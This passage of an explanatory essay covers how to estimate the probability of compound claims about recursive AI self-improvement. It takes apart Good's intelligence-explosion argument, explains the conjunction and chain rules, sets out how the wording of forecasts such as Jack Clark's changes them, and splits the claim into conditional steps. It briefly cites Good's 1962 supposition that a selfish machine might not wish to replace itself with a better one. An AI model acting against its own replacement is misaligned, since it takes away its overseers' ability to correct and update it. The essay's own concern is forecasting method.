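# Estimating the probability of compound claims about recursive self-improvement in AI

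## What the claims say and why they are compound

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term whether people still do almost all of the work or AI systems do all of it, and whether the gains fizzle out or escalate. By that standard, RSI is already under way on a small scale. One of Ord's examples is an AI system that designed a more efficient method of multiplying matrices, an operation that AI models perform constantly.

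The claims that people argue about are stronger. The usual claim is that AI systems will be able to do AI research, that companies and governments will let them, that the gains will compound, and that all this will happen by some date. This claim is compound, meaning it is true only if every part is true. The parts rest on different evidence and can be false for different reasons, so an overall impression is an unreliable basis for a probability.

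### Good's argument, taken apart

The British statistician Irving John Good gave the idea its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion,'" he wrote, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea back to Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, and to a 1959 sketch by Good.

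Good's argument takes up two sentences and reads like a single step, but it contains a good many.

Somebody has to build the machine, and then the machine has to do the design work. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) remarked that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a much better one, and proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. The more pressing doubt in 2026 is whether people will allow machines to do the design work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when AI systems could match human researchers at equal cost from when they actually take over the research, because regulation or slow adoption can keep people in the work. It also mentions that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the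 first three months of 2026.

The design step also has to repeat, because a single better successor would be an impressive invention but not recursive self-improvement. The first machine has to make a second, the second has to make a third, and so on. Ord points out that Good left this implicit.

A series of improvements can continue forever without speeding up. If each generation improves on the last by half the previous percentage (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5), improvement never stops, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. "Unquestionably" is therefore too strong. Cunningham and colleagues use a series of economic models to show that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input limits the loop. Their rough calculation suggests that, as of mid-2026, the loop is too weak for progress to accelerate without outside help, though they think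 it is getting stronger.

How far the process goes is a further question. In 1962 Good considered a ceiling on machine intelligence and thought it "odds on" that none exists. Ord lists several ceilings much lower than the limits of intelligence itself, including the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. Progress might also be uneven across abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think near-term acceleration is more likely in narrow abilities, such as optimising algorithms, than in the broad abilities that most of the economy depends on. In that case AI progress would have accelerated by one measure while people remained better than AI at many tasks.

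The last component is the date. In 1962 Good guessed 1978. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quotes the more careful forecast that Good attached to his argument in 1965, that it was "more probable than not" that within the twentieth century someone would build an ultraintelligent machine and that it would be the last invention people need make. The founding text thus already put a probability on a compound claim, which turned out false because nobody built the machine. Good was surest that such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion, and that part went untested. The miss is evidence against his sense of timing but very little evidence against the explosion, so a critic who cites it as a refutation conflates two components. Vinge's own forecast, that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, is still open.

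### The feedback loop and its frictions

Good imagined a single machine that outdoes everyone at everything. The version under discussion in 2026 starts with less capable systems. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in AI research and development (R&D) in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then do more of the research, faster and to a higher standard. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

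The loop can run through hardware or software. Better chips require factories that take years to build, but a company can put a better AI model to work on research almost at once. Most of the recent argument therefore concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which better software drives the acceleration while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed.

Engineers have long used computers to design the next computers, so this kind of feedback is not new, but the share of the work that the technology does might be. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The figure is self-reported, and code is only one part of research, but it suggests that the part of the loop in which AI helps develop AI is under way.

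Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an automated workforce could become. They calculate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is the fragment of text that a language model produces at each step). In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ. The range is 2 million to 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. The calculation assumes AI systems that match human experts and cost no more to run than present ones, so it is not evidence that full automation is coming.

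Against the loop stand at least five frictions:

- **Diminishing returns.** In fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, steady progress has required more and more researchers as the easy discoveries ran out.
- **Compute.** Researchers test ideas by running experiments on expensive chips, so a larger workforce with the same chips may mostly wait its turn.
- **Data.** The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.
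- **Tasks that resist automation.** If people must still do some part of the work, that part can set the pace for everything else.
- **Slow processes.** A large training run can take three months or more, however clever the people or programs that designed it.

Chan and colleagues judge that automation could overcome these frictions, but call the evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect. Economists use growth equations to model how the frictions trade off against a growing workforce. The logic of the compound claim depends only on the fact that a single friction, if strong enough, can prevent the acceleration even when the other four are weak.

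### Probability as degree of belief

A probability for a claim of this sort is a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how confident a person is given their evidence. It can't be measured as a frequency, because the next ten years will happen only once. Good was a prominent defender of this Bayesian view, in which a person starts with a personal probability and revises it as evidence comes in. According to an article in Gizmodo, Good did not believe in God but gave God's existence a small positive probability, because no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. His "unquestionably" seems at odds with that policy, because it leaves no room for doubt.

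Degrees of belief are personal, but they can still be criticized. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a person states match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent probability, about 70 percent of them happen. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Good's "more probable than not" is compatible with 55 percent, and someone who says 55 percent should expect to be wrong almost half the time.

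A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the assumption that another is true. For most people, the probability that AI progress accelerates dramatically *given that* AI systems can carry out all of AI research is much higher than the overall probability that it accelerates dramatically. Two people can agree on the conditional probability and still disagree about the overall one, because they disagree about how likely the assumption is to be true.

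Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 equally likely futures. We can sort them by whether AI systems become able to do all of AI research by a certain date, and by whether AI progress accelerates dramatically by that date.

| | Progress accelerates | Progress does not accelerate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI can do all the research | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| AI cannot do all the research | 2 | 38 | 40 |
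| Total | 32 | 68 | 100 |

The probability that AI can do the research is 60 percent. The probability of acceleration is 32 percent overall, and 50 percent given that AI can do the research (30 futures out of 60). The compound claim, that both happen, has a probability of 30 percent, which is lower than that of either part. Under the conjunction rule, a compound claim is never more probable than its least probable part, because every future in which the whole claim is true is also one in which each part is true.

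The rule sets only an upper limit. If we knew just the totals, 60 and 32, the overlap could be anything from 0 to 32, depending on how closely the two events go together. The correct calculation multiplies 0.60 by the conditional probability of acceleration given that AI can do the research, 0.50, which gives 30 percent. Multiplying 0.60 by 0.32 gives about 19 percent, which is too low because acceleration is far more common in the futures where AI can do the research.

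So adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable. If the author also specifies which company gets there first, some of the 30 futures no longer fit the story, and no new ones do. The fuller story may still be easier to picture, and so easier to believe. The same rule applies to sceptics. Many different events could make "The loop will stall" true. Adding "because experiments run short of chips, and this will be plain by 2028" makes the claim compound and a good deal less probable.

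### Why the number matters in 2026

Governments have to decide how much to prepare for an intelligence explosion, and some preparations are far more burdensome than others. In their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion could bring dangerous capabilities faster than society can adapt to them, weaken human control over AI systems, and erode the checks that states, companies and branches of government exert on one another. They want policymakers to track how far companies have automated their research, develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion, and prepare for its effects. They want this done in advance because an explosion, once begun, would move too fast for normal policymaking. They rest their case more on the size of the stakes than on a stated probability, and that may be enough to justify the lighter measures. A duty to report a few indicators, for example,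 could be worth having even at a probability of a few percent. Powers to halt research in data centres are harder to justify, because they would delay benefits and a government could abuse them to favour one company, a danger the paper itself raises. Whether such powers are justified depends a good deal on whether the probability of an explosion within a few years is nearer 3 percent or 40 percent.

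### The order of work

An analyst first words the claim with a date and a test, so that people who disagree now could agree later on whether it came true. The analyst then splits the claim into steps and estimates how probable each step is if the earlier ones have happened. Base rates, the frequencies with which comparable things have happened in the past, give a starting point that doesn't depend on current excitement about AI. Measured trends in AI capabilities and research may then justify moving away from that starting point. The analyst also asks experts and forecasters, and checks their records where they have any. Many of the best-informed people work for the companies concerned or campaign against them, so the analyst discounts for advocacy. The evidence these people produce should affect the estimate, but whether the analyst likes them should not. Finally, the analyst combines the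 probabilities of the steps into one, compares it with a direct guess at the whole claim, and revises it when new evidence arrives.

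## Wording the claim so that it can come out true or false

The claim "recursive self-improvement by 2030" has a date but no agreed test. By Ord's standard, it is already true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) uses the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, which Anthropic says has not happened and is not inevitable. One forecaster could therefore answer 100 percent and another 20 percent when they disagree only about what the term means. Cunningham and colleagues found the term used so inconsistently that they based their analysis on a narrower one, self-sustaining acceleration.

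### What the wording has to fix

"AI progress" can mean the efficiency of algorithms (how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability), scores on tests of ability, the output of researchers, or the effect on the economy. These can change at different rates. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithms might improve faster and faster while abilities do not, for example if there is a hard ceiling on what models can do. Chan and colleagues admit that it is unclear how a single measure should weigh a system that does old tasks more cheaply against one that does new tasks.

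Whether progress is accelerating also depends on the scale used to measure it. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Suppose the best score rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 120 in the next. The gain is steady in points, but in percentage terms it slows from 10% to about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the score. On that scale, a steady gain in points is steady percentage growth, and any increase in the points gained per year is an acceleration. The same data can therefore support "slowing", "steady" or "accelerating", depending on the scale, which few forecasts mention.

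Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as years of advances in months or less, which covers a wide range of speed-ups. Two years of progress in eleven months is about twice the normal pace, while five years in two months is thirty times. A person could reasonably expect the first and dismiss the second. Chan and colleagues acknowledge in their endnotes that a precise test for an intelligence explosion is tricky, and they leave it to future work.

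The claim also needs a number for how long the acceleration lasts, because it can be brief. Suppose that running a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and that AI researchers are good at improving only one of them. Even if they reduced the computing power used by that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. A claim that progress "will accelerate" is true during the spurt but looks wrong two years later, when the spurt has ended.

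"By 2027" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, so the claim needs an exact date. Conditions are harder to word. Self-sustaining acceleration means acceleration without growth in human labour or computing hardware, but AI companies add both every year. Nobody will directly observe what would have happened without that growth, so someone has to estimate it. That is one reason to name a judge in advance. Another is that the companies hold much of the evidence, and a question that relies on their unpublished data may never be answered.

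### The claims from weak to strong

Arguments about RSI conflate at least seven claims, which the table lists in rough order of strength. The definitions of automatability, self-sustaining acceleration and the mathematical explosion follow Cunningham and colleagues.

| Claim | What has to be true |
| --- | --- |
| Contribution | AI systems do some of the work of making better AI systems. |
| Automatability | AI systems could, on their own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost. |
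| Automation | AI systems actually do all of the research and engineering. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, with no growth in outside inputs. |
| Multiple of today's pace | Progress runs at a stated multiple of a stated baseline, such as twice or ten times. |
| Broad acceleration | The abilities that most of the economy depends on speed up, as well as those useful for AI research. |
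| Mathematical explosion | Capability goes to infinity in a finite time. |

Cunningham and colleagues call the last of these an "intelligence explosion". Chan and colleagues use the same term for a pace many times today's, caused by AI. The two definitions differ enormously.

Cunningham and colleagues ask by what percentage, *E*, the flow of new improvements rises when the level of algorithmic efficiency, *A*, is 1 percent higher and outside inputs stay the same. If *E* is constant, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A* raised to the power *E* − 1. With *E* at 0.8, each doubling of *A* takes about 15 percent longer than the one before: 12 months, then 13.8, then 15.8. With *E* at exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months. With *E* at 1.2, the doublings take 12 months, 10.4, 9.1 and so on, and progress accelerates without any increase in outside inputs. If *E* stayed at 1.2 forever,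 the doubling times would add up to less than eight years, and *A* would become infinite at the end of that time.

Chan and colleagues rule out a mathematical explosion because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited, so *E* must drop at some point. A forecaster should therefore give the mathematical explosion a probability of practically zero, but can still give a substantial probability to an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense.

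The claims in the table are not ordered so that each implies the one above it. Automation implies contribution, and it nearly implies automatability, since a company has little reason to hand all its research to systems that are worse or more expensive than people. But research could be automatable without being automated, because of regulation or slow adoption.

Full automation can also happen without self-sustaining acceleration. If *E* is 0.8 after AI systems have replaced every human researcher, each doubling still takes longer than the last. The pace of progress may jump at the start, when a company adds millions of automated researchers to a few thousand human ones. It might triple and then fall, while remaining a multiple of the old pace for a while.

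AI progress could also accelerate without full automation. In Cunningham and colleagues' models, acceleration depends on the strength of the feedback, and AI assistance could strengthen it enough while people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a financial loop that needs no automated researcher, in which better models bring in more revenue, the revenue pays for more chips, and the chips are used to produce better models. An investment boom alone could double the pace of progress, so a claim about RSI has to specify the cause of the acceleration.

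Broad acceleration also requires better algorithms to keep improving broad abilities, and that effect may grow or shrink as algorithms improve. If it shrinks fast enough, AI systems could get better at optimising code faster and faster while their usefulness in, for example, a hospital grows no faster than before.

### A coherence check

Some of these relations put limits on the numbers. If claim X implies claim Y, the futures in which Y is true are the X futures plus any others:

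P(Y) = P(X) + P(Y without X)

The last term can't be negative, so P(X) can't exceed P(Y). The conjunction rule is the special case in which Y is one part of X.

Chan and colleagues note that a software intelligence explosion, as they define it, requires self-sustaining acceleration. The explosion therefore cannot be more probable than the acceleration by the same date. Someone who gives the explosion 35 percent by 2030 and the acceleration 25 percent has to change at least one number, though the inconsistency does not show which. Terms must match as well, since "ten times the pace" implies "twice the pace" only if both use the same measure and baseline. A claim with a 2028 deadline implies the same claim with a 2030 deadline, but not the reverse.

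Neither automation nor acceleration implies the other, so either could be the more probable. But their probabilities still limit how likely one can be given the other. Suppose a forecaster gives automation 60 percent and accepts the 20 percent that a group of experts gave in 2025 to a threefold acceleration by 2029. Ignoring small differences in the dates, the probability that both happen is at most 20 percent. The probability of such an acceleration *given* automation is then at most 20 out of 60, or one in three. A forecaster who finds that absurdly low should revisit the 60 or the 20 percent.

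### What Jack Clark forecast

A May 2026 forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shows how much depends on wording. In *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) puts the chance of AI research and development with no human involved by the end of 2028 at 60 percent or more. He explains this as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end of the essay, he gives a figure of about 60 percent and describes the event as a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, being able to train a successor version of itself. Elsewhere he expects an example of a model training its successor "within a year or two", at least as a proof of concept with a model behind the frontier.

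These are three different events. "Could plausibly build" is weaker than "is able to train", and both are about ability, while an example of a model training its successor requires the training to actually happen. The proof of concept is much easier than the frontier version, as Clark notes, because frontier models are expensive and take a great deal of skilled human work.

He gave 30 percent for 2027. If that means by the end of 2027, then he puts another 30 points on 2028, and the probability that it happens in 2028, given that it hasn't happened earlier, is 30 out of 70, or 43 percent. He expects the delay because research needs some creativity, which AI systems have not yet shown in a major way. He also said in advance what a miss would mean, which few forecasters do and which makes his forecast more useful than most. If there is no such system by the end of 2028, he will conclude that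 the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to invent their way around.

None of Clark's wordings mentions the pace of progress. On a literal reading, a successor would count even if it took longer to build than a human team would have needed and was no better than the system that built it. Clark thinks AI systems could push the field forward without much creativity, though more slowly than if they had novel insights. Most of his evidence concerns whether they can write code, reproduce published papers and fine-tune small models. He argues that these skills may be enough because most AI research is methodical engineering, in which people scale a system up, see what breaks and fix it. This argument supports automation but leaves open how quickly the automated engineers would run out of problems to fix.

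Clark seems to expect acceleration. The essay discusses systems that become much smarter than the people supervising them, and he told Axios, a news outlet, that the trend would, if anything, speed up. But his 60 percent estimate was for automation, and he gave no figure for acceleration given automation.

News reports soon attached the number to stronger claims. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had "Intelligence explosion" in its headline and reported a 60 percent or higher chance of a model "fully training its successor", omitting Clark's "could plausibly". The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* called the successor "more powerful", a comparison missing from Clark's definition. It also gave the earlier date as "by 2027", which a reader could take to mean before 2027 starts, although Clark had written that he did not expect it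 in 2026. Anthropic's own wording also became stronger. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quoted a June post by the company on systems that might build "more capable successors", this time with no probability.

Specialists did it too. Cunningham and colleagues list Clark's 60 percent among the best evidence for acceleration, and quote it without the "plausibly" that appears on his site. By their own definitions, he forecast something close to automatability, which they warn against confusing with acceleration. His 60 percent is not a probability of acceleration, though it is relevant because automation would make acceleration more likely.

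Each of these changes is small, and most make the claim stronger. A stronger claim can't be more probable than the weaker one it implies, and is usually less probable, yet the estimate stayed at 60 percent.

### The forecast as a question

To turn Clark's forecast into something that a judge could settle, one has to make choices that he left open. One version would be: *By 31 December 2028, will an AI system have trained a successor to a frontier model, with no human involvement in the research?* The answer is yes if all of these conditions hold:

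1. When the work starts, the AI system in charge is among the ten highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. AI systems choose the design and the data, write the code, run the experiments and train the new model from scratch. People may supply money, chips and electricity, set the goal beforehand, and stop the work for safety reasons. They may not fix bugs or choose between research options.
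3. The new model scores at least as high on the index as the system that made it.
4. The developer publishes an account, and an outside evaluator with access to the records confirms it by 30 June 2029. Without confirmation the answer is no.

Every condition in the question affects its probability. The question asks what AI systems have *done* because an ability that nobody has tried to use is hard to verify. This version can't be more probable than one about ability alone, and it may be less probable, since a company might have a capable system and keep people in charge anyway. Requiring the system to train a model from scratch also lowers the probability, because that is harder than adjusting an existing model. The ban on human bug fixes is strict, since a single repair would disqualify a project lasting months. A more lenient version might allow people to do 1 percent of the work, measured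 in hours.

Requiring confirmation lowers the probability again. If the event has a 60 percent chance of happening, and a developer that achieves it has an 80 percent chance of disclosing it and getting it confirmed, the question has a 48 percent chance of resolving yes. A forecaster should state this adjustment, or readers will think the lower number reflects doubt that the event will happen.

The table shows how much wording alone can change a forecast. The numbers are invented, but one person with a consistent view of the future could give all of them.

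| Event by the end of 2028 | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| An AI system could train a small successor, well behind the frontier | 85% |
| An AI system could train a frontier successor | 60% |
| An AI system does so, with outside confirmation | 40% |
| It does so, and the successor scores higher than its parent | 35% |
| All of that, and AI progress doubles in pace within the next year | 12% |

A journalist could report any number from 12% to 85% as this person's probability that "AI will build itself". Vague wording also makes the forecast hard to score afterwards. Suppose that in 2028 a laboratory shows an AI system training a small model unaided, but nobody has done the same with a frontier model. Clark's supporters could say the proof of concept made his forecast true, his critics could say the forecast required a frontier model, and his text would support either reading.

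Acceleration needs a separate question, such as whether the best score on the index rises by at least twice as many points in the year after the event as in the year before it. Forecasters can also answer this question for the case in which the event does not happen, using a fixed calendar year in place of the year after. Comparing the two answers shows how much of the expected acceleration the forecaster attributes to full automation.

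### The companies' yardsticks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, includes a test of this kind. The policy lists the capability levels at which Anthropic thinks stronger precautions are necessary. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated AI research as met if its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

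To meet the acceleration condition, Anthropic has to observe or expect overall AI capabilities progressing at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without such contributions. It must be plausible that automation, as opposed to more staff or more chips, is a substantial cause, and the trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration.

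A footnote gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two normal years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computing power keeps growing at its normal rate, algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, so doubling the overall pace requires tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. The baseline also makes a large difference. A 2025 version of the policy estimated normal growth at about 35-fold a year, so a doubled year came to roughly 1,000-fold.

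Even this careful wording was ambiguous. The February text referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and Anthropic (2026) explained in the policy's change log in April that readers had taken this to mean either doubling the rate of progress or doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic chose the rate of progress. The two meanings are very different, because researchers who get twice as much done do not necessarily produce twice the progress.

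The "or" makes this threshold hard to use for forecasting. In 2025 Anthropic treated the automation of entry-level research and dramatic acceleration as separate thresholds. The 2026 policy combines full replacement of the research staff and a doubled pace in one threshold, either of which would meet it. If the company announced that it had crossed the threshold, forecasters would not know from that alone which of the two had happened. A question about the threshold also gets a higher probability than a question about acceleration alone. Because the policy requires only that Anthropic "expect" an acceleration, the company could declare one before it shows up in the data. Anthropic also makes the determination itself. A forecaster who uses this threshold should ask about each case separately and name an outside judge.

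OpenAI set goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had the intern, which it defines as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a strong claim about AI's contribution to research, but people still set the priorities. The name of the 2028 goal leaves open whether they still would, what the system may cost to run, and how much of the company's research it has to do. Neither goal includes a rate of progress. If OpenAI announces in March 2028 that it has its automated researcher, someone who forecast automation will need to see the definition before counting the forecast as correct, and someone who forecast acceleration will have to look at the pace of progress instead.

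## Splitting the claim into conditional steps

Once a claim has a date and a test, an analyst can split it into parts, estimate each part, and combine the results using the chain rule. For three parts, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The first factor covers all futures, and each later factor covers only those in which every earlier part has come true. For example, among the futures in which A and B both happen, P(C given A and B) is the share in which C also happens.

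The pseudonymous writer niplav (2024) illustrates the rule by estimating the probability that someone's wife will get bread from the bakery today. There is a 75 percent chance that she remembers. If she remembers, there is a 99 percent chance that the car works. If both are true, there is a 70 percent chance that the bakery is open, and if it is open, there is a 90 percent chance that it still has bread. Multiplying the four numbers gives a 47 percent chance that she gets bread.

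The result is correct only if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Suppose the bakery has no bread on days when it is closed. The probability that it has bread on any given day is then 0.7 × 0.9, or 63 percent. Someone who used 63 percent for the last step instead of 90 would get 33 percent overall, because they would be counting the closed days twice. People can make the same mistake when forecasting AI. A person may doubt that companies will automate their research mainly because they doubt that AI systems will be good enough. That doubt should lower the probability that the systems will be good enough, but not the probability that companies would use them to automate research if they were.

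### What makes a good step

A step belongs in the chain only if the claim would be false without it. "Machines will be conscious" fails this test. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had minds. He also notes that a system well below human level could start the process if it were good enough at improving itself. So a chain that requires AI to surpass people at everything, like Good's machine, leaves out some futures in which the claim is true.

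Each step should also be a claim that evidence can support or weaken. For example, a company can test whether AI systems complete projects that take a skilled person three months, but it is hard to say what would count as those systems acquiring "research taste".

Steps must not repeat one another or the conclusion. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) rules out any step whose test overlaps with the test for the final question. Overlap is harder to spot when two steps share a cause. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of how far software progress responds to extra research labour come from years when computing power was growing fast, and may be too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips. A forecaster who lowers the estimate for that reason, and then lowers the probability of the next step because experiments need chips, would count the same shortage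 twice.

Finally, each question should state the earlier steps as assumptions. For example, "Will developers let AI systems do their research?" should become "If AI systems can do nearly all AI research by the end of 2029, will developers let them?" The added condition limits the question to a world in which AI has improved quickly and governments may be more alarmed than they are now.

### Five steps to a software intelligence explosion

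Suppose the claim is that, by 31 December 2030, AI systems improving their own software will have brought three years' worth of AI progress within twelve months, on a roughly fixed stock of chips. A year's worth is the average yearly rise in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 2024 and 2025. The main route to this outcome has five steps:

1. Capability: by the end of 2029, AI systems can do nearly all AI research and engineering at a cost that developers would pay.
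2. Deployment: if they can, at least one leading developer gives them most of its research, early enough to meet the deadline.
3. Returns: if it does, the extra research labour would be enough to triple the pace of progress, supposing that chips and data never ran short and nobody had to wait for results.
4. Bottlenecks: if so, the pace still triples with the chips, data and waiting times that developers actually face.
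5. Duration: if so, the faster pace lasts long enough to fit three years' worth of progress into twelve months.

Evidence on capability comes from tests and from research inside the companies. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from seconds in 2023. One automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

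"Nearly all" also needs a number. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) points out that if programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole runs at most ten times faster. If research works the same way, it could become three times faster with a tenth of it left to people, but not twenty times faster.

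The best evidence on deployment is how much work developers already hand over to AI. Anthropic estimates that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Political barriers may slow deployment, and Cunningham and colleagues have given them more weight since the Trump administration, which had earlier taken a hands-off approach, reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model. Current behaviour is only a partial guide to this step, because systems that could do nearly all AI research would be more valuable to developers than today's systems and more worrying to governments.

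The returns step depends largely on the returns to research effort, which economists write as *r*. Once AI systems do all the research, better software amounts to a larger research workforce. Progress then accelerates for as long as *r* stays above 1, because the growth in the workforce outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and slows if *r* is below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose work Chan and colleagues rely on, obtained central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, but in two of them the 90 percent range extends well below 1.

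The claim requires only a certain pace of progress, which the initial jump from automation might supply even if *r* is not above 1, so "*r* is above 1" should not be the whole step. Suppose *r* were 0.9, and ideas became harder to find at the rate in Chan and colleagues' central figures. After the jump, the pace would fall by only about a fifth for every tenfold improvement in software, so twelve months might still bring three years' worth of progress.

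Computing power is the most contested bottleneck. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found, from limited data, that a software explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. More efficient algorithms would not solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear whether experiments must grow this way, because researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones. Data may be less of a constraint in mathematics and coding, where models can learn from their own attempts by checking which ones succeed. In biology, they may have to wait for laboratory results. Developers could avoid some of the wait for training runs by repeatedly improving the same model, but nobody knows how much progress this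 would allow.

There is little evidence on how long the acceleration would last. On Chan and colleagues' central figures, software progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half, when the software would be about 360 times as good. The calculation holds *r* constant, though they accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. A fixed stock of chips could end the acceleration sooner. Some algorithms bring large gains only in large training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until developers have enough computing power to use them.

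The deadline also makes the other steps depend on when AI systems become able to do the research. If that happens by the end of 2027, the other steps have three years. If it happens only in December 2029, they have little more than the twelve months that the claim itself requires. A growth equation gives a single date for each set of inputs. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that the equation Chan and colleagues use cannot show how uncertain the date is, or how a lag in deployment would affect it. A forecaster can account for both by estimating the probability that the capability first arrives in each year, working through the remaining steps separately for each year, and adding the resulting probabilities. They can be added because the capability can first arrive in only one year.

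### Other routes, and the tree

Multiplying the conditional probabilities of the five steps gives the probability that the claim comes true by one route. If it could also come true another way, its probability is higher.

Partial automation might be enough, even with people still doing a substantial part of the research. A financial loop in which better models bring in revenue that buys more chips might also be enough, although investors rather than customers currently finance most of the spending at AI companies. AI could also speed up progress by designing better chips or automating their production. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Tom Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can cause an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate.

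Of these routes, only partial automation leads to a *software* intelligence explosion. The hardware and revenue routes depend on more or better chips, so they count towards the broader claim that AI brings three years' worth of progress within twelve months by any means. The analyst has to choose between the two claims before adding up the routes' probabilities.

For two routes, A and B, the rule is:

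P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

Suppose software alone would be enough in 20 out of 100 futures, hardware and revenue would be enough in 15, and either route would be enough without the other in 10. Adding 20 and 15 gives 35, but this counts those 10 futures twice, so at least one route is enough in 25. With more than two routes, it is easier to take them in order and count only the futures that each one adds. In this example, software accounts for 20 futures, and hardware and revenue add 5 of the remaining 80, which again gives 25.

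Even this can miss some futures, because the routes can succeed together even if each would fail alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' fullest model, progress accelerates when the combined strength of three feedback channels exceeds 1. One channel is the research loop, and the other two run through revenue. If their strengths were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, none would be enough alone, but the total would be 1.1. The analyst therefore has to ask whether the routes would be enough together.

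The whole estimate can be drawn as a tree. It splits first on the capability question, and each "yes" leads to the next question, in the order deployment, returns, bottlenecks and duration. Five "yes" answers mean a software intelligence explosion. A "no" at any of the five leads to the question of whether AI systems and people together improve software fast enough anyway. If they do, that is also a software intelligence explosion. If they don't, the next question is whether software gains, better chips and revenue together bring three years' worth of progress within twelve months. If so, only the broader claim is true, and if not, both claims are false. Every future follows exactly one path through the tree, so the probabilities of the paths add up to 100 percent, and the probability of each claim is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that make it true.

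The same question can have different answers on different branches. Partial automation may still be powerful if a law keeps people involved in the research. But if the returns are too low even with millions of automated researchers, a mixture of people and AI systems is unlikely to do better.

### Chalmers's premises and Thorstad's objections

Philosophers have split the claim differently. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

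1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

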